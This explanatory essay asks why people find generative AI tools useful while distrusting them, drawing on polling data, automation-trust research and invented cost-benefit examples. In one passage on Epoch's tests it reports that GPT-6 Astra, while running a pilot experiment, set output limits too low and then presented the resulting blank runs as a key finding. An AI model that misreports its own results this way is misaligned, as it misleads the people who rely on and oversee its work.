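# Why people find AI tools useful while thinking them unreliable

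## What "unreliable but useful" means

Generative AI tools are programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that produce text, code or images in response to requests in ordinary language. In surveys, many regular users say they do not trust what these tools produce. Psychologists, economists and engineers have studied similar mixtures of use and doubt for decades, mostly with older machines such as autopilots and alarms. Finding a tool useful while thinking it unreliable is not necessarily a contradiction, because the two judgements are often about different things.

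A bookkeeper might use a chatbot every working day to draft emails to late payers, find spreadsheet formulas and get the gist of a clause in a lease. She would not file a tax return using its figures without working through them herself. She reads every email before she sends it, so a clumsy draft wastes only a minute, and she can test a formula on rows where she already knows the total. But she might not discover a wrong tax rule until a year later, when she is charged a penalty. When she calls the chatbot useful, she is comparing her day with it to her day without it, but when she says she doesn't trust it, she is thinking of something like the tax return. She would be inconsistent if she filed the return unchecked and then told a pollster that nobody should rely on the chatbot's answers.

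Much of the puzzle comes from using "reliable" and "useful" loosely. Reliability is how often a tool's output is right on a particular kind of task. A chatbot may be right 99% of the time on formulas and 70% of the time on tax, so its reliability can't be stated without naming the task. Usefulness is how much better off a person is with the tool than with the best alternative, after accounting for the effort of checking and the harm from mistakes. A tool that is right 95% of the time adds little for someone whose colleague at the next desk is right 99% of the time and happy to help, but one that is right 60% of the time may be worth having for someone with nobody to ask, provided the wrong answers are easy to spot.

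Trust is a person's belief that a tool's output will be right or will serve them. Reliance is acting on that output. Researchers have to ask people about trust but can observe reliance, and the two do not always match. Acceptance is broader and means approving of a technology's use, including by and on other people. The bookkeeper may like her own chatbot and still object if the tax office uses one to decide whom to audit.

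### Same average, different tool

An average hides where the errors fall. Suppose two tools each answer 400 questions, 100 on each of four subjects, with these (invented) results:

| Right answers out of 100 | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet formulas | 80 | 100 |
| Grammar | 80 | 100 |
| Lease clauses | 80 | 95 |
| Tax rules | 80 | 25 |
| Average | 80 | 80 |

Tool B is a high-variance tool, meaning that its output quality differs widely between attempts or tasks, whatever its average. Anyone who has seen the table would probably choose Tool B and avoid using it for tax questions. Someone who hasn't seen the table is worse off, because fifty perfect formulas give no warning that Tool B may get the first tax question wrong. Tool A fails often enough on every kind of task to keep its user in the habit of checking.

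Quality can also vary between attempts at the same task. If each attempt is marked out of 100, one tool might score 80 every time while another scores 100 on four attempts in five and 0 on the rest. Both have a mean of 80, but their standard deviations are 0 and 40. Tools with the same mean can differ in spread only if partial marks are possible. If every answer is either right or wrong, two tools that are each right 80% of the time have the same spread and can differ only in which questions they get wrong.

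### Why the output varies

A chatbot's answers depend partly on chance, by design. The language model behind it builds each answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. If "yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "no" has 0.3, about three in ten answers to the same question will begin with "no". Each drawn token affects the probabilities for the tokens after it, so an early draw can change the rest of the answer. Developers can reduce the randomness, but this makes the answers less varied.

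The wording of a request still affects the answer. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of riddles that AI systems can get wrong once someone rephrases them. Two people who want the same thing but word their requests slightly differently may form different opinions of the tool.

AI tools also show jagged performance, failing at tasks people find easy while succeeding at tasks they find hard. Anthis and colleagues describe, for example, systems that can summarise vast amounts of text and use dozens of languages, yet can miscount the letters in a common word. With people, difficulty is a fair guide to where mistakes will occur. An accountant who can work out the finances of a merger can presumably add up a column of numbers. The same inference fails for a language model, so its errors are hard to anticipate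 even when they are rare.

A tool can be unlike a human without seeming unreliable. Anthis and colleagues point out that a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else, yet people rely on it without hesitation because it behaves as they expect. Few people could say that a chatbot behaves as they expect.

### How uneven the tools are in late 2026

Miscounted letters are now an old example. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, tested Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 at length and concluded that the jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" (made-up facts), which makes it harder to describe. In one test, the model had to rebuild as a website a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick's own checks and checks with other AI systems found no major errors. But the first version was accurate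 but dull, the second was a children's game with bells to ring, and the model detected neither problem.

Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, also asked for a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year. The plan would have been impressive from a team of MBA students, but Mollick stopped the experiment before launch, worried that the business would take customers' money and give them nothing good in return. Mollick knows these tools very well and takes the same position as the bookkeeper.

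In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 still averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, though the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

The marking scheme explains how a model can score 82% without passing any task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the scheme for an earlier round, in October. Graders have a list of what they would expect from a human employee's work, and the score is the share of the list that the output satisfies. Only 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over. A chart that meets eight of its ten requirements scores 80% and goes back for revision. If reliability means producing work that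 is fit to hand in, Fable 5.2's reliability on the November tasks was zero, but the average quality of its work was fairly high. These scores do not measure usefulness. Hong and colleagues think such output can help, though a person still has to find and fix each mistake.

Some mistakes are much easier to find than others. In the October round, Fable 5.1 produced a chart so crammed with information that a designer could reject it at a glance. GPT-6 Astra, running a pilot experiment on other models, set their output length limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. The write-up presented these blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the conclusion would have had little reason to doubt it.

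There are reasons to be cautious about the zero. The October round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Each model got about as much background as a new hire would, then one attempt with no human help, whereas real users send work back with comments, as Mollick did. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Dropping tasks that AI can already do makes it look somewhat worse than it is in the office.

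Results on freelance work are less absolute. The Remote Labor Index collects real paid projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported in July 2026 that Claude Fable 5, an older model than those in Epoch's tests, matched or beat the professional's work on 15.8% of projects. The best agent at the benchmark's release had managed 2.5%. A client who hired Fable 5 for a single project could have been delighted with the work, but probably would not have been.

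The results in mathematics and physics look much better than these. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes a test of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 a problem. In the same month, it averaged 65% on Epoch's office work.

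A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread, was made with AI in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions in passing that it was made with Claude and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. If the Lean code states the right theorem and passes the check, the proof stands however many attempts failed before it, and nobody needs to trust the model. Epoch's research tasks and the bookkeeper's tax return have no such checker, although an accountant comes close for the tax return.

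Users also describe this unevenness within a single model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz still considers it "highly useful" for people who can set up the work so that this weakness doesn't matter.

### Relying too much and too little

Engineers faced a version of this problem with autopilots, process controllers and other automatic systems long before chatbots. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews the research on how people work with such systems and borrows two terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997) for what goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation when its performance doesn't justify it. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned,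 and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. Operators in some paper mills refused to use automated controllers, and the mills lost much of the benefit.

Good use depends on trust calibration, the match between how far people trust or rely on a tool and how reliable it is. In Lee and See's scheme, trust that exceeds a system's capabilities leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of them leads to disuse. Low trust can therefore be correct, as when people distrust the tax answers of a tool that is often wrong about tax.

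Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. This is slightly different from believing that the agent is accurate. They insist that the attitude is also distinct from behaviour. An operator may trust a machine but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because doing so is more effort than it's worth. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect the decision. The same reasoning covers the bookkeeper, who has little trust in the chatbot but uses it constantly because checking a draft email takes so little effort.

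People with more trusting attitudes toward automation can even be better at catching its failures. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught only 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust. This is only one result, but it is a reason not to infer people's checking habits from their answers to a question about trust.

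Trust also needs to be calibrated for each subject, not just on average. Someone who gives every answer from Tool B an 80% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated over the 400 questions but wrong about each of the four subjects. They waste effort checking grammar answers and trust tax answers far too much. These errors grow as the tool's accuracy varies more between subjects. Lee and See would say that this person's trust has poor resolution, because large differences in capability produce little difference in trust, if any. It also has low functional specificity, because it applies to the system as a whole rather than to its separate functions.

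Finer-grained trust requires information, which Lee and See divide into three kinds: performance (what the automation does and how well it has done it), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Trust that depends on only one of these tends to be fragile. Most chatbot users have little besides performance to go on. They cannot follow the computation, and they can learn almost nothing about the tool's weaknesses from a purpose as broad as "anything you can type". If Lee and See are right, these users' trust should be easily shaken.

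Trust should also change when a tool's capability changes, which Lee and See call temporal specificity. This is hard when a new version arrives every few weeks. Epoch now partly automates its basic charts, but a designer whose opinion of AI charts was a year old might still be drawing every one by hand.

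## What surveys show about using AI and trusting it

US polls since 2024 have found that use of AI is growing quickly while trust in its output stays low. The clearest comparison comes from two Quinnipiac University Poll reports, both titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025 and 2026). They are based on telephone interviews with 1,562 adults in April 2025 and another 1,397 in March 2026.

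| Share of US adults who ... | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| think they can trust AI's information most or almost all of the time | 22% | 21% |
| expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% | 55% |
| think the people leading AI development do not represent their interests | 37% | 47% |
| expect AI to reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% |

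The trust row shows the share of respondents who thought they could trust AI-generated information "almost all of the time" or "most of the time". The other choices were "only some of the time" and "hardly ever". The drop from 22% in 2025 to 21% in 2026 is within the margins of error (2.5 and 3.3 points), so it isn't evidence that trust is falling.

The rise in research use may be a little smaller than it looks. In 2025, interviewers skipped the list of uses for anyone who had just said they never used AI tools, but in 2026 they read it to everyone. Hearing the list may have reminded some people who think of themselves as non-users of a time they had used one.

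Other pollsters found similar growth, though. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Of these, 49% said they "ever use" a chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and 24% said they used one every day. In August 2024, 33% said they had "ever used" one. More people should have said yes to the older wording, since it includes those who tried a chatbot once and gave up, so the true growth was probably more than 16 points.

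### Is trust falling?

Over a longer period, Americans' confidence in AI's information seems to have improved. For *State of the Facts 2026*, funded by the non-profit USAFacts, AP-NORC asked 1,036 adults in July and August 2026 how confident they were that information from AI chatbots or search results is "reliable and factual". (AP-NORC is run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.) The share who were not very or not at all confident fell from 64% in 2024 to 49%, far more than sampling error would explain. Most of the increase in confidence was among the "somewhat confident", who rose from 30% to 41%, while the "extremely" and "very" confident together rose from 5% to 9%.

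This is consistent with Quinnipiac's flat trend. The improvement could have come before April 2025 or after March 2026, and the two questions also measure different changes. Someone who used to think AI was right a third of the time and now thinks it is right half the time might move from "not very" to "somewhat" confident, but would still tell Quinnipiac that they can trust it only some of the time.

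Even a pollster's own summary can confuse use with trust. The press release from AP-NORC (2026) reports that use of AI-powered search results rose from 7% to 15%. In the full results, those figures are the shares of people who trusted AI a great deal or quite a bit for accurate information about the outcome of an election, and the 2024 question was about chatbots. The release also reports daily chatbot use of 11%, less than half of Pew's figure, because the question covered only getting information about the government.

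### How the wording changes the answer

In its own poll for the *AI Adoption Report* (2026), NORC asked 1,090 adults in November 2025, "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" Half had "some" or "a lot" of trust, more than twice the 21% Quinnipiac found four months later. Trust is unlikely to have fallen that much so quickly. The table below sorts the answers to the three trust questions into high, middle and low.

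| Poll | High trust | Middle | Low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORC, November 2025 | 5% (a lot) | 45% (some) | 50% (not much or none) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 21% (most or almost all of the time) | 49% (only some of the time) | 27% (hardly ever) |
| AP-NORC, July–August 2026 | 9% (extremely or very confident) | 41% (somewhat) | 49% (not very or not at all) |

In each poll, between 41% and 49% of people gave the middle answer, so the headline figure depends on how the pollster counts them. NORC counted them as trusting AI, which puts trust at 50%. Quinnipiac grouped them with the people who hardly ever trust AI, which puts distrust at 76%. The word "only" in Quinnipiac's middle answer also makes it sound like a complaint, but trusting a high-variance tool "only some of the time" may be correct. A well-informed user of Tool B, which gets every formula right and most tax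 questions wrong, should give that answer.

People also have different things in mind when they hear "AI". When Gottfried and colleagues asked for the first type that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and 7% images and videos. Someone thinking of fake videos and someone thinking of spreadsheet help could give opposite answers about trust even if they agree about both uses.

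Survey answers also change when the question names a task. In an earlier poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, about half of the public trusted chatbots to give reliable information on practical tasks like cooking and home maintenance. But most people, including 56% of those who used AI, were not confident that chatbots' health information was accurate. This variation in trust by task looks like what Lee and See call functional specificity. When people are asked about AI in general, they have to average their differing opinions of it across tasks.

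The same problem affects questions about use. In surveys from February and March 2026, Quinnipiac and Pew each found that 20% of adults used AI for "medical advice", while SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026), with 1,343 adults, found that 29% had used it in the past year for information or advice about their physical health. Looking up what a blood test measures probably counts as health information, but many people wouldn't call it medical advice.

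Low trust in AI is also partly a general suspicion of information. AP-NORC asked how much people trusted various sources for information about the government. Only 7% trusted AI chatbots a great deal or quite a bit, but the figures were also low for federal agencies (11%), social media (12%) and national newspapers (20%). Public broadcasting, the most trusted source on the list, got 27%. Some of the distrust is still about AI, since chatbots came last and 71% of people trusted them only a little or not at all, a higher share than for any other source.

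### The people who do both

In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 51% of adults had used AI for research, and 76% trusted it only some of the time or hardly ever. Some of the users may be among the 21% who trust it. But 51% and 76% add up to 127%, so at least 27% of adults must have used AI for research despite trusting it only some of the time or hardly ever.

The 2025 Quinnipiac poll allows a better estimate, because it broke down trust by how often people used AI tools. Among the 16% of adults who used them "very often", 55% trusted AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever. Among the 25% who used them "sometimes", 74% did. By Quinnipiac's fairly strict standard of trust, then, about 27% of all adults used AI tools at least sometimes while doubting them, or two-thirds of everyone who used them that often.

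Heavier users trust AI more. In the same poll, 43% of people who used AI very often trusted it most or almost all of the time, compared with 11% of people who never used it. NORC used a looser measure of trust and found a wider gap. Among daily users, 80% had some or a lot of trust, compared with 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never used AI in their personal lives.

NORC concludes that trust and use reinforce each other. This is plausible, but a single survey can't show it. People may use AI more because they already trust it, or trust it more because it has worked for them, or those it disappointed may have stopped using it. Education could also increase both trust and use. NORC found that 78% of people with a bachelor's degree used AI personally and 61% trusted its information, compared with 50% and 41% of people with no education beyond high school.

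Health is the hardest case to explain, since mistakes can be serious and many users doubt the answers. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 1,919 chatbot users about their health questions. Half used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms, 39% to understand lab results, and 29% to help decide whether to see a doctor or other provider. These figures don't separate people who stay home because of a chatbot's answer from those who take the answer to a doctor, and who therefore rely on it much less.

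People's alternatives to a chatbot probably matter as well. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found slightly higher trust among people without regular access to care. They may find even a mediocre tool useful because they have nobody else to ask. If they trust AI more because they need it more, their trust is badly calibrated, since their need doesn't make its answers more accurate.

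### Programmers and people outside the US

Programmers are a good group for testing whether people doubt AI because they are unfamiliar with it, since many programmers use it all day and can run its code to see whether it works. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed more than 49,000 developers (*Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI*, 2025) from 177 countries (Computing, *Stack Overflow developer survey identifies “trust gap” in AI development tools*). The share who used AI tools or planned to rose from 76% in 2024 to 84% in 2025. Over the same year, the share who distrusted the accuracy of the output rose from 31% to 46% (The Letter Two, *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises*, 2025).

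So trust did fall sharply in this group, though the reason is less clear. Developers may have started giving the tools harder work, or the newest users may have held off earlier because they were sceptical. The survey is from mid-2025, and the tools have improved greatly since then.

Doubt was still common in 2026. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), a smaller survey, found that lack of trust in the results was the most common barrier to learning with AI, reported by 38% of daily users and 47% of weekly users. Only 1% of respondents used AI alone, while 58% combined it with technical documentation. *Stack Overflow Survey* (Waters, 2026) describes a similar division of labour in programming, where AI tools do much of the drafting and developers verify and debug the code themselves.

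The sample may be skewed. Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own channels, so developers who have stopped visiting the site because a chatbot answers their questions are presumably less likely to take part, and they may be the ones who trust AI most. Comparisons with later years also need care because Stack Overflow changed its question about use in 2026, as Our World in Data notes. It now asks which kinds of AI tools or agents people use at work.

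The pattern extends beyond Americans and programmers. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted in late 2024 and early 2025. It found that 66% used AI regularly and 46% were willing to trust it. Across the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, trust in AI had fallen. People in emerging economies used and trusted AI more than people in advanced ones. The trust questions were about AI systems broadly, so the 46% is not comparable with the US figures for trust in AI's information.

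Trust in AI fell among developers between 2024 and 2025 and has fallen in those 17 countries since 2022, but the US public's trust in information from AI has not fallen since 2024.

### Accuracy, society and companies

A person can use AI every day, doubt its answers and expect it to damage society without contradicting themselves. The first is a behaviour, the second is a judgement about the output, and the third is a forecast about millions of other people, including employers, advertisers and governments. The bookkeeper might like her chatbot, think it is poor at tax and worry that her profession will shrink.

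The trends suggest that people judge AI's accuracy separately from its effects on their lives and society. In the year when Quinnipiac's trust figure stayed flat, the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points, and the share expecting fewer jobs rose by 14. In AP-NORC's surveys, confidence in AI's information was higher in 2026 than in 2024, but pessimism about its effect on society also grew. 52% of adults expected AI to do more to hurt society than to help it over the next ten years, up from 44% in September 2025.

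People who fear that AI will take jobs may also have some respect for what it can do. Some of the 70% who expect fewer jobs may think employers will replace people with something worse, but presumably many of them think the tools will be good enough to do the work.

Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 were the age group most likely to use chatbots and the most pessimistic about AI. In this group, 66% used chatbots, and 48% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 14% expected a positive one. Among people aged 65 and over, 23% used chatbots and 35% expected a negative effect.

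People are less pessimistic about the effect on themselves than about the effect on society. In the same survey, 40% of all adults expected a negative effect on society and 16% a positive one. For the effect on them personally, the figures were 31% and 23%. When asked about the present, 61% of chatbot users said chatbots helped them be more productive, and 58% said chatbots helped them be better informed. About one in ten said chatbots hurt them in each respect.

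People can distrust AI companies even when they trust the tools' accuracy. Someone may believe a chatbot's answers and still object to how its maker handles their data. In Lee and See's terms, this is a doubt about purpose, and better performance wouldn't remove it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 59% of adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Using AI also doesn't mean accepting it in every role. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 80% were unwilling to have an AI program as their direct supervisor.

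People's views of AI's usefulness and reliability aren't completely separate. In NORC's survey, 56% of people with some or a lot of trust in AI's information thought AI would make society better, compared with 5% of people with no trust at all. Good experiences with AI might make people hopeful about it in general. Some people who dislike AI may also give the lowest answer to every question about it, including questions about accuracy. When a poll asks only about trust in general, researchers can't tell whether a low answer is a considered estimate of accuracy or a protest against AI.

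### Usefulness as the reason for use

Long before chatbots, researchers studying office software separated usefulness from other reasons for using a system. The best-known account is the technology acceptance model, which Davis tested in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (1989). According to the model, people's use of a system depends mainly on how far they believe it would improve their performance at work (perceived usefulness) and how far they believe using it would be free of effort (perceived ease of use).

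Davis tested this in two studies. In the first, 112 IBM employees in Canada rated an email system and a text editor, and reported how much they used them. In the second, 40 business students tried two graphics programs for about an hour, rated them, and predicted how much they would use them.

| Correlation with use | Current use (IBM employees) | Predicted use (students) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | 0.63 | 0.85 |
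| Perceived ease of use | 0.45 | 0.59 |

A correlation of 0 means that the ratings had no linear relationship with use, and 1 means that they predicted it perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in use that goes along with the ratings, which is about 40% for usefulness in the first study and 72% in the second. Once Davis took usefulness into account, ease of use added little to the prediction. He suggested that ease affects use mostly by making a program more useful, since people get more out of a program that takes less effort.

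The statements in Davis's final usefulness scale cover things like working faster, being more productive and finding the job easier, but not whether the system's output is correct. Errors matter in this model only through their effect on usefulness or effort, so a chatbot that makes mistakes can score highly if its user can still finish the job sooner.

The polling company Verasight surveyed 2,000 US adults in December 2025 for *AI Adoption in 2026* (2026) and found that 22% never used AI tools. The most common reason these non-users gave was that they had not found a use for the tools (48%). Distrust came second at 37%, followed by worries about AI's effect on society (29%) and about privacy (26%). Only 3% said that AI was too expensive.

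Lack of interest also came first in the Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues, but distrust was much more common there. Of adults who didn't use chatbots, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% concern about how their personal information would be used, and 45% distrust of chatbots' accuracy. Another 30% called distrust a minor reason. The higher distrust may be partly because Pew asked about chatbots, which half of adults didn't use, while Verasight's non-users were the fifth who avoided AI tools altogether. Pew also asked people to rate each reason as major, minor or not a reason, which makes it easy to agree with several.

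Distrust can keep people from using AI, then, but that explanation overlaps with not finding it useful. Someone who wants a chatbot only for tax questions and expects wrong answers has no use for it, and could truthfully give either reason. The bookkeeper has the same low opinion of its tax answers but uses it every working day. A poll about trust in AI might record both simply as distrustful.

Davis's correlations are limited evidence about causes. The same people rated the programs and reported their own use, so a wish to seem consistent, or a good mood, could have raised the correlations. The students' figure of 0.85 relates their opinion of the programs to their prediction of how much they would use them, and nobody checked whether they went on to do so. Use could also have raised the ratings, because people who use a program a lot discover more things to do with it.

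Self-reports are probably even less reliable for AI, because it now appears in products that people use for other reasons. When Gottfried and colleagues asked whether people ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 60% said yes, 30% said no and 10% weren't sure. Some of the 60% will have acted on a summary, while others will have scrolled past it to a website they trusted more.

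## When a tool that makes mistakes is worth using

Davis asked people how useful they thought a program was. A fallible tool's actual usefulness depends on how often it is right, how much harm its mistakes do, and how much work it takes to find them. Suppose the bookkeeper asks her chatbot how to treat an unusual expense. The amounts below are invented and include the value of her time.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
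|---|---|---|
| p | chance that the answer is right | 0.8 |
| B | worth of a right result | $100 |
| L | cost of an error she doesn't notice | $400 |
| a | cost of asking | $2 |
| c | cost of checking | $10 |
| d | share of errors that a check catches | 0.9 |
| r | cost of redoing a wrong answer | $60 |

If she acts on the answer without checking it, its average value to her is:

pB − (1 − p)L − a

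She gains B when the answer is right, loses L when it is wrong, and pays a either way. With these numbers, the value is 80 − 80 − 2 = −$2, even though the chatbot is right four times in five, because one unnoticed error cancels out the gain from four right answers and she still pays a.

If she checks every answer, the value becomes:

B[p + (1 − p)d] − (1 − p)[dr + (1 − d)L] − c − a

She now gets a right result 98% of the time, because 80% of the answers were right to begin with and she catches and redoes nine-tenths of the other 20%. Each error she catches costs her $60 of extra work, and each one she misses still costs $400. The total is 98 − 10.8 − 8 − 12 = $67.20. This assumes that redone work is always right and that she never throws out a good answer.

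So checking an answer for $10 makes a worthless chatbot valuable, even though the chatbot is no more accurate. But if a check costs $70, perhaps because she has to read the tax guidance from the beginning, the value drops to $7.20.

She could also answer the question herself. If she is right 95% of the time and the work costs her $60 of effort, that is worth 95 − 20 − 60 = $15. The chatbot is worth $52.20 more than this with the cheap check and $7.80 less with the expensive one. She should use it if a check costs less than $62.20. This is slightly more than the $60 cost of doing the work herself because the checked answers are right more often than her own.

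The loss from an unnoticed error, L, matters as much as accuracy, p. An unchecked answer breaks even when p equals (L + a)/(B + L), which is 80.4% here. If an unnoticed error cost only $20, the chatbot would break even at 18% accuracy. This calculation counts a $400 loss as four times as bad as a $100 loss, though people may not weigh errors that way.

### When checking pays

Subtracting the first formula from the second gives the value that checking adds:

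(1 − p)d(B + L − r) − c

In the example, this is $79.20 minus the cost of the check. If the chatbot were right 99% of the time, this would be $3.96 minus the cost, so a $10 check would not be worth making. A sensible user of a very accurate tool will therefore let some errors through.

People seem to adjust in this direction. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) pooled experiments on automated warning systems and found that people verified the automation's advice more often when it was less reliable. In Schuler's own experiments, participants used an automated aid to search for threats in images while doing a tracking task on another display. They gave up some accuracy on the images to free up attention for the tracking. An observer who scored only the images would have thought they were relying on the aid too much.

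A check is worth less when the errors are hard to see. If the bookkeeper caught only 30% of errors instead of 90%, using the chatbot with a $10 check would be worth $14.40, slightly less than doing the work herself. The blank results that GPT-6 Astra wrote up as a finding are more worrying than Fable 5.1's overcrowded chart because they are harder to notice.

A more accurate tool can also be less useful. Suppose a new version of the chatbot is right 90% of the time, but its remaining errors are so plausible that she catches only half of them. If checking costs $10, the new version is worth $60, compared with $67.20 for the old one, because she now misses an error in 5% of answers, up from 2%, and each missed error costs her $400.

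### When unevenness helps

A tool whose accuracy varies by subject can be worth more than a steady one if the user knows where it fails. Tools A and B, from the earlier table of invented results, are both right 80% of the time on average. If a right answer is worth $100 and an unnoticed error costs $400 on every subject, both tools are worth an average of −$2 per question when nobody checks the answers. But Tool B is worth $98 per question on formulas and grammar, $73 on lease clauses and −$277 on tax.

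Someone who knew this would use Tool B for everything except tax and answer the tax questions alone, for an average of $71 per question without checking anything. Tool A is equally unreliable on every subject, so its user can't avoid its errors by skipping one. If a check costs $10, Tool A is worth $67.20, but if a check costs $70, the user would be better off working alone.

Variation between attempts can also help if the user can choose among them. Suppose two tools write drafts whose quality follows a bell curve. The steady tool averages 70 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and the erratic tool averages 60 with a standard deviation of 20. The best of five independent drafts is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 76 for the steady tool and 83 for the erratic one.

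| Average quality of the draft used | Steady tool | Erratic tool |
|---|---|---|
| One draft, unseen | 70 | 60 |
| Best of two | 73 | 71 |
| Best of three | 74 | 77 |
| Best of five | 76 | 83 |

If a draft is sent without anyone reading it first, the steady tool is clearly better, because about 31% of the erratic tool's drafts score below 50 and almost none of the steady tool's do. If someone reads the drafts and keeps the best one, the erratic tool is ahead by the third draft.

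Choosing takes skill, though. If the user's ranking of drafts correlates at only 0.5 with their real quality, the advantage from choosing is halved, and the steady tool is better even with five drafts (73 to 72). Reading five drafts also takes time, and drafts from the same model may not be independent. If the model has misinterpreted the request, all five could be wrong in the same way.

Mollick had to do this judging for the Auden course, because the model didn't identify any problems with either of its versions. Mathematics is at the other extreme, because a computer can pick out the correct proofs. A model that proves a theorem once in a thousand tries could therefore be extremely useful, while the same success rate would make it useless for writing emails.

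### Is there a minimum reliability?

The break-even point in these formulas changes with every cost, yet engineers often quote a single figure of about 70%. The figure comes from Wickens and Dixon (2007), who pooled experiments on automated aids that help people detect or diagnose something. They reported using 35 comparisons from 20 studies, but Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), who re-examined the work for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Separation Management*, count 16 studies.

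Every experiment compared people working with an imperfect aid to people working without one. The participants could always see the raw information, and they knew the aid made mistakes. Wickens and Dixon scored a comparison +1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it, and 0 if there was no significant difference. They gave a few scores of +2 or −2 to studies that tested several levels of reliability. The straight line they fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%), so an aid below about 70% was more likely to harm performance than to help it.

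Rein and colleagues wanted to know whether software that predicts when aircraft will come too close together was accurate enough to put on air traffic controllers' main displays. They repeated Wickens and Dixon's analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, using the size of each effect rather than only its direction and statistical significance. Their line crossed zero at 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, which is too wide to help much in deciding whether to install an aid.

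The threshold also depends on two of the 12 studies, the only ones that found an aid made performance worse. Both came from the same research group and used similar flying tasks. Without them, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a break-even point.

Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the results. In one study, an aid that was 67% reliable improved performance on an artificial visual search by about three standard deviations, a very large gain. In another, an aid that was 64% reliable made people worse at operating a simulated drone. The drone operators had several tasks while the searchers had only one, so attending to a poor aid may have hurt the operators' performance more.

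"70% reliable" can also describe very different aids, because reliability in these studies includes the times when the aid correctly stayed silent, which add up easily when the event is rare. One aid in the set was 95% reliable but detected only 40% of the events it was meant to find. The aircraft software was above the threshold when Rein and colleagues counted many correct silences and below it when they counted none. The 70% figure is best read as a rough average for people monitoring displays in the experiments of that period, and there is no good reason to apply it to a chatbot that drafts emails.

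People combine their own judgement with an aid's rather badly, although in principle a weak aid shouldn't hurt anyone who can ignore it and a strong one should help a lot. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) asked people whether images contained more blue or orange dots. The colours were split 52% to 48%, so the task was hard. An automated aid gave its own answer, which was right 93% of the time.

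The researchers compared people's performance with seven mathematical models of how two judges might reach a joint decision. People did about as well as the two least efficient models predicted, and far worse than they could have done by making the best use of the aid. Flipping a coin whenever two opinions differ is one inefficient way to combine them. If a person is right 80% of the time and the aid 93%, this method is right 86.5% of the time on average, so the person would do better to copy the aid every time.

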